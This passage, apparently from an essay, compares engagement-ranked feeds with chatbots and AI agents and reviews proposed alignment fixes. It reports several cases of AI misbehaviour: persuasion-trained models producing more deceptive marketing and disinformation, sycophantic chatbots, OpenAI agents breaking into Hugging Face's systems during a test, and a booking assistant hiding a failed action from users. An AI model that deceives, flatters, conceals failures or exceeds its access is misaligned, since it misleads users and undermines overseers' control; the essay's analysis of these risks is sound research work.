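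There is less evidence about advertising. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These models were writing advertisements and posts. An assistant that earns money by carrying advertisements would have similar incentives but might behave differently.

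We also don't know how often engaging chatbots make people's lives worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations ran more than twice as long as they otherwise would. A study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes, though the researchers caution that the link isn't causal. Loneliness may lead people both to flirt with chatbots more and to use them more.

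### What feeds and chatbots share

| | Engagement-ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Posts that other people wrote | Text it writes itself, and sometimes actions |
| Objective | Mostly predicted reactions | Many signals, which may include users' reactions |
| Source of personalization | Logged behaviour | What the user says, and memory of earlier chats |
| Contact | Often many times a day | Repeated, usually when the user asks for something |

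Feeds and chatbots are similar enough for the basic argument to apply. In both cases a company treats human reactions as evidence of value, and the system learns which reactions it can get from whom and interacts with the same people repeatedly. Researchers who had studied feeds could have predicted the GPT-4o episode quite easily, but so could researchers who had studied only language models, and some did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a 2021 warning about "sycophant models", and Anthropic had a test for flattery in 2022. The episode therefore supports the claim that feeds and chatbots share a problem, but it is weak evidence that people needed to study feeds to understand that problem.

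Some differences between feeds and chatbots make chatbots riskier, and others make them easier to align. A chatbot has more ways to manipulate. A feed can make a man angrier about a parking charge only if somebody has written an angry post about it, while a chatbot can write one for him, using what he said last week. But a company can also read what its chatbot writes and train it to meet a written standard, whereas a harmful feed may consist of posts that are each unobjectionable. Chatbots are also trained on other reward signals, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, which flattery can't improve. An ordinary feed's formula has no equivalent.

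### Agents that exceed their authority

Rohin Shah thought that people worried about advanced AI should work on it directly, and events in 2026 have strengthened his case. Several of the year's most serious AI incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI described the incident in an August 2026 technical report.

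Recommenders are a poor model of agents that break into computer systems. A feed can't use a password, write a program or reach a computer that its owner hasn't connected it to. Better estimates of what people value wouldn't have helped much, since nobody doubted that Hugging Face would object to a break-in. Secure test environments, strict permissions and people watching what the agents do are more useful, and research on feeds offers almost no guidance on any of them.

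The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained falls between the two kinds of system. It hid a failed action from users because they rated only what they could see. An agent that writes software could conceal a failed test for the same reason. A feed's user doesn't see the posts it left out either, but she isn't relying on the feed to tell her whether a job got done.

The idea that an objective can reward the wrong thing carries over to agents, but most of the findings about feeds don't. Work on preferences that change, such as Carroll and colleagues' 2024 theory, is a partial exception, because an assistant that advises someone for years could change what that person wants.

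### Whether anyone has used the methods

No published study appears to have applied a preference-shift penalty or an anchor variable to a language model. Williams and colleagues mention the 2022 penalty and Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives as proposed fixes, but don't test them. They think it's unclear whether either would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. The engagement formula has carried over most clearly, and Slingshot uses it with extra signals and safety checks.

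The penalty would be hard to use because it needs a forecast of how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence, and a conversation can change far more than the two-dimensional tastes in the 2022 simulation. Companies often penalize a chatbot during training for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, as Meta did. This limits changes in the chatbot but only indirectly limits changes in its users, and a small change in tone might still make someone dependent on it.

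An anchor looks easier to find, because the thumbs-down button resembles Twitter's "See less often". The method assumes that people never use the button on something they value. Suppose users give a thumbs down to 10% of the answers they don't value, to 2% of flattering answers and to 12% of answers that tell them they were wrong. By Milli and colleagues' formula, users would then value 80% of the flattery and −20% of the criticism. The company could tell from the negative figure that its assumption was false. But if criticism got a thumbs down 9% of the time, the result would be 10%, a plausible figure that would hide the error.

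Deliberative feedback has got a little further, but only as a plan. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. A simpler version would be to ask people for feedback again later. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Asking a month later might capture that regret, which a rating collected when the draft appeared would miss.
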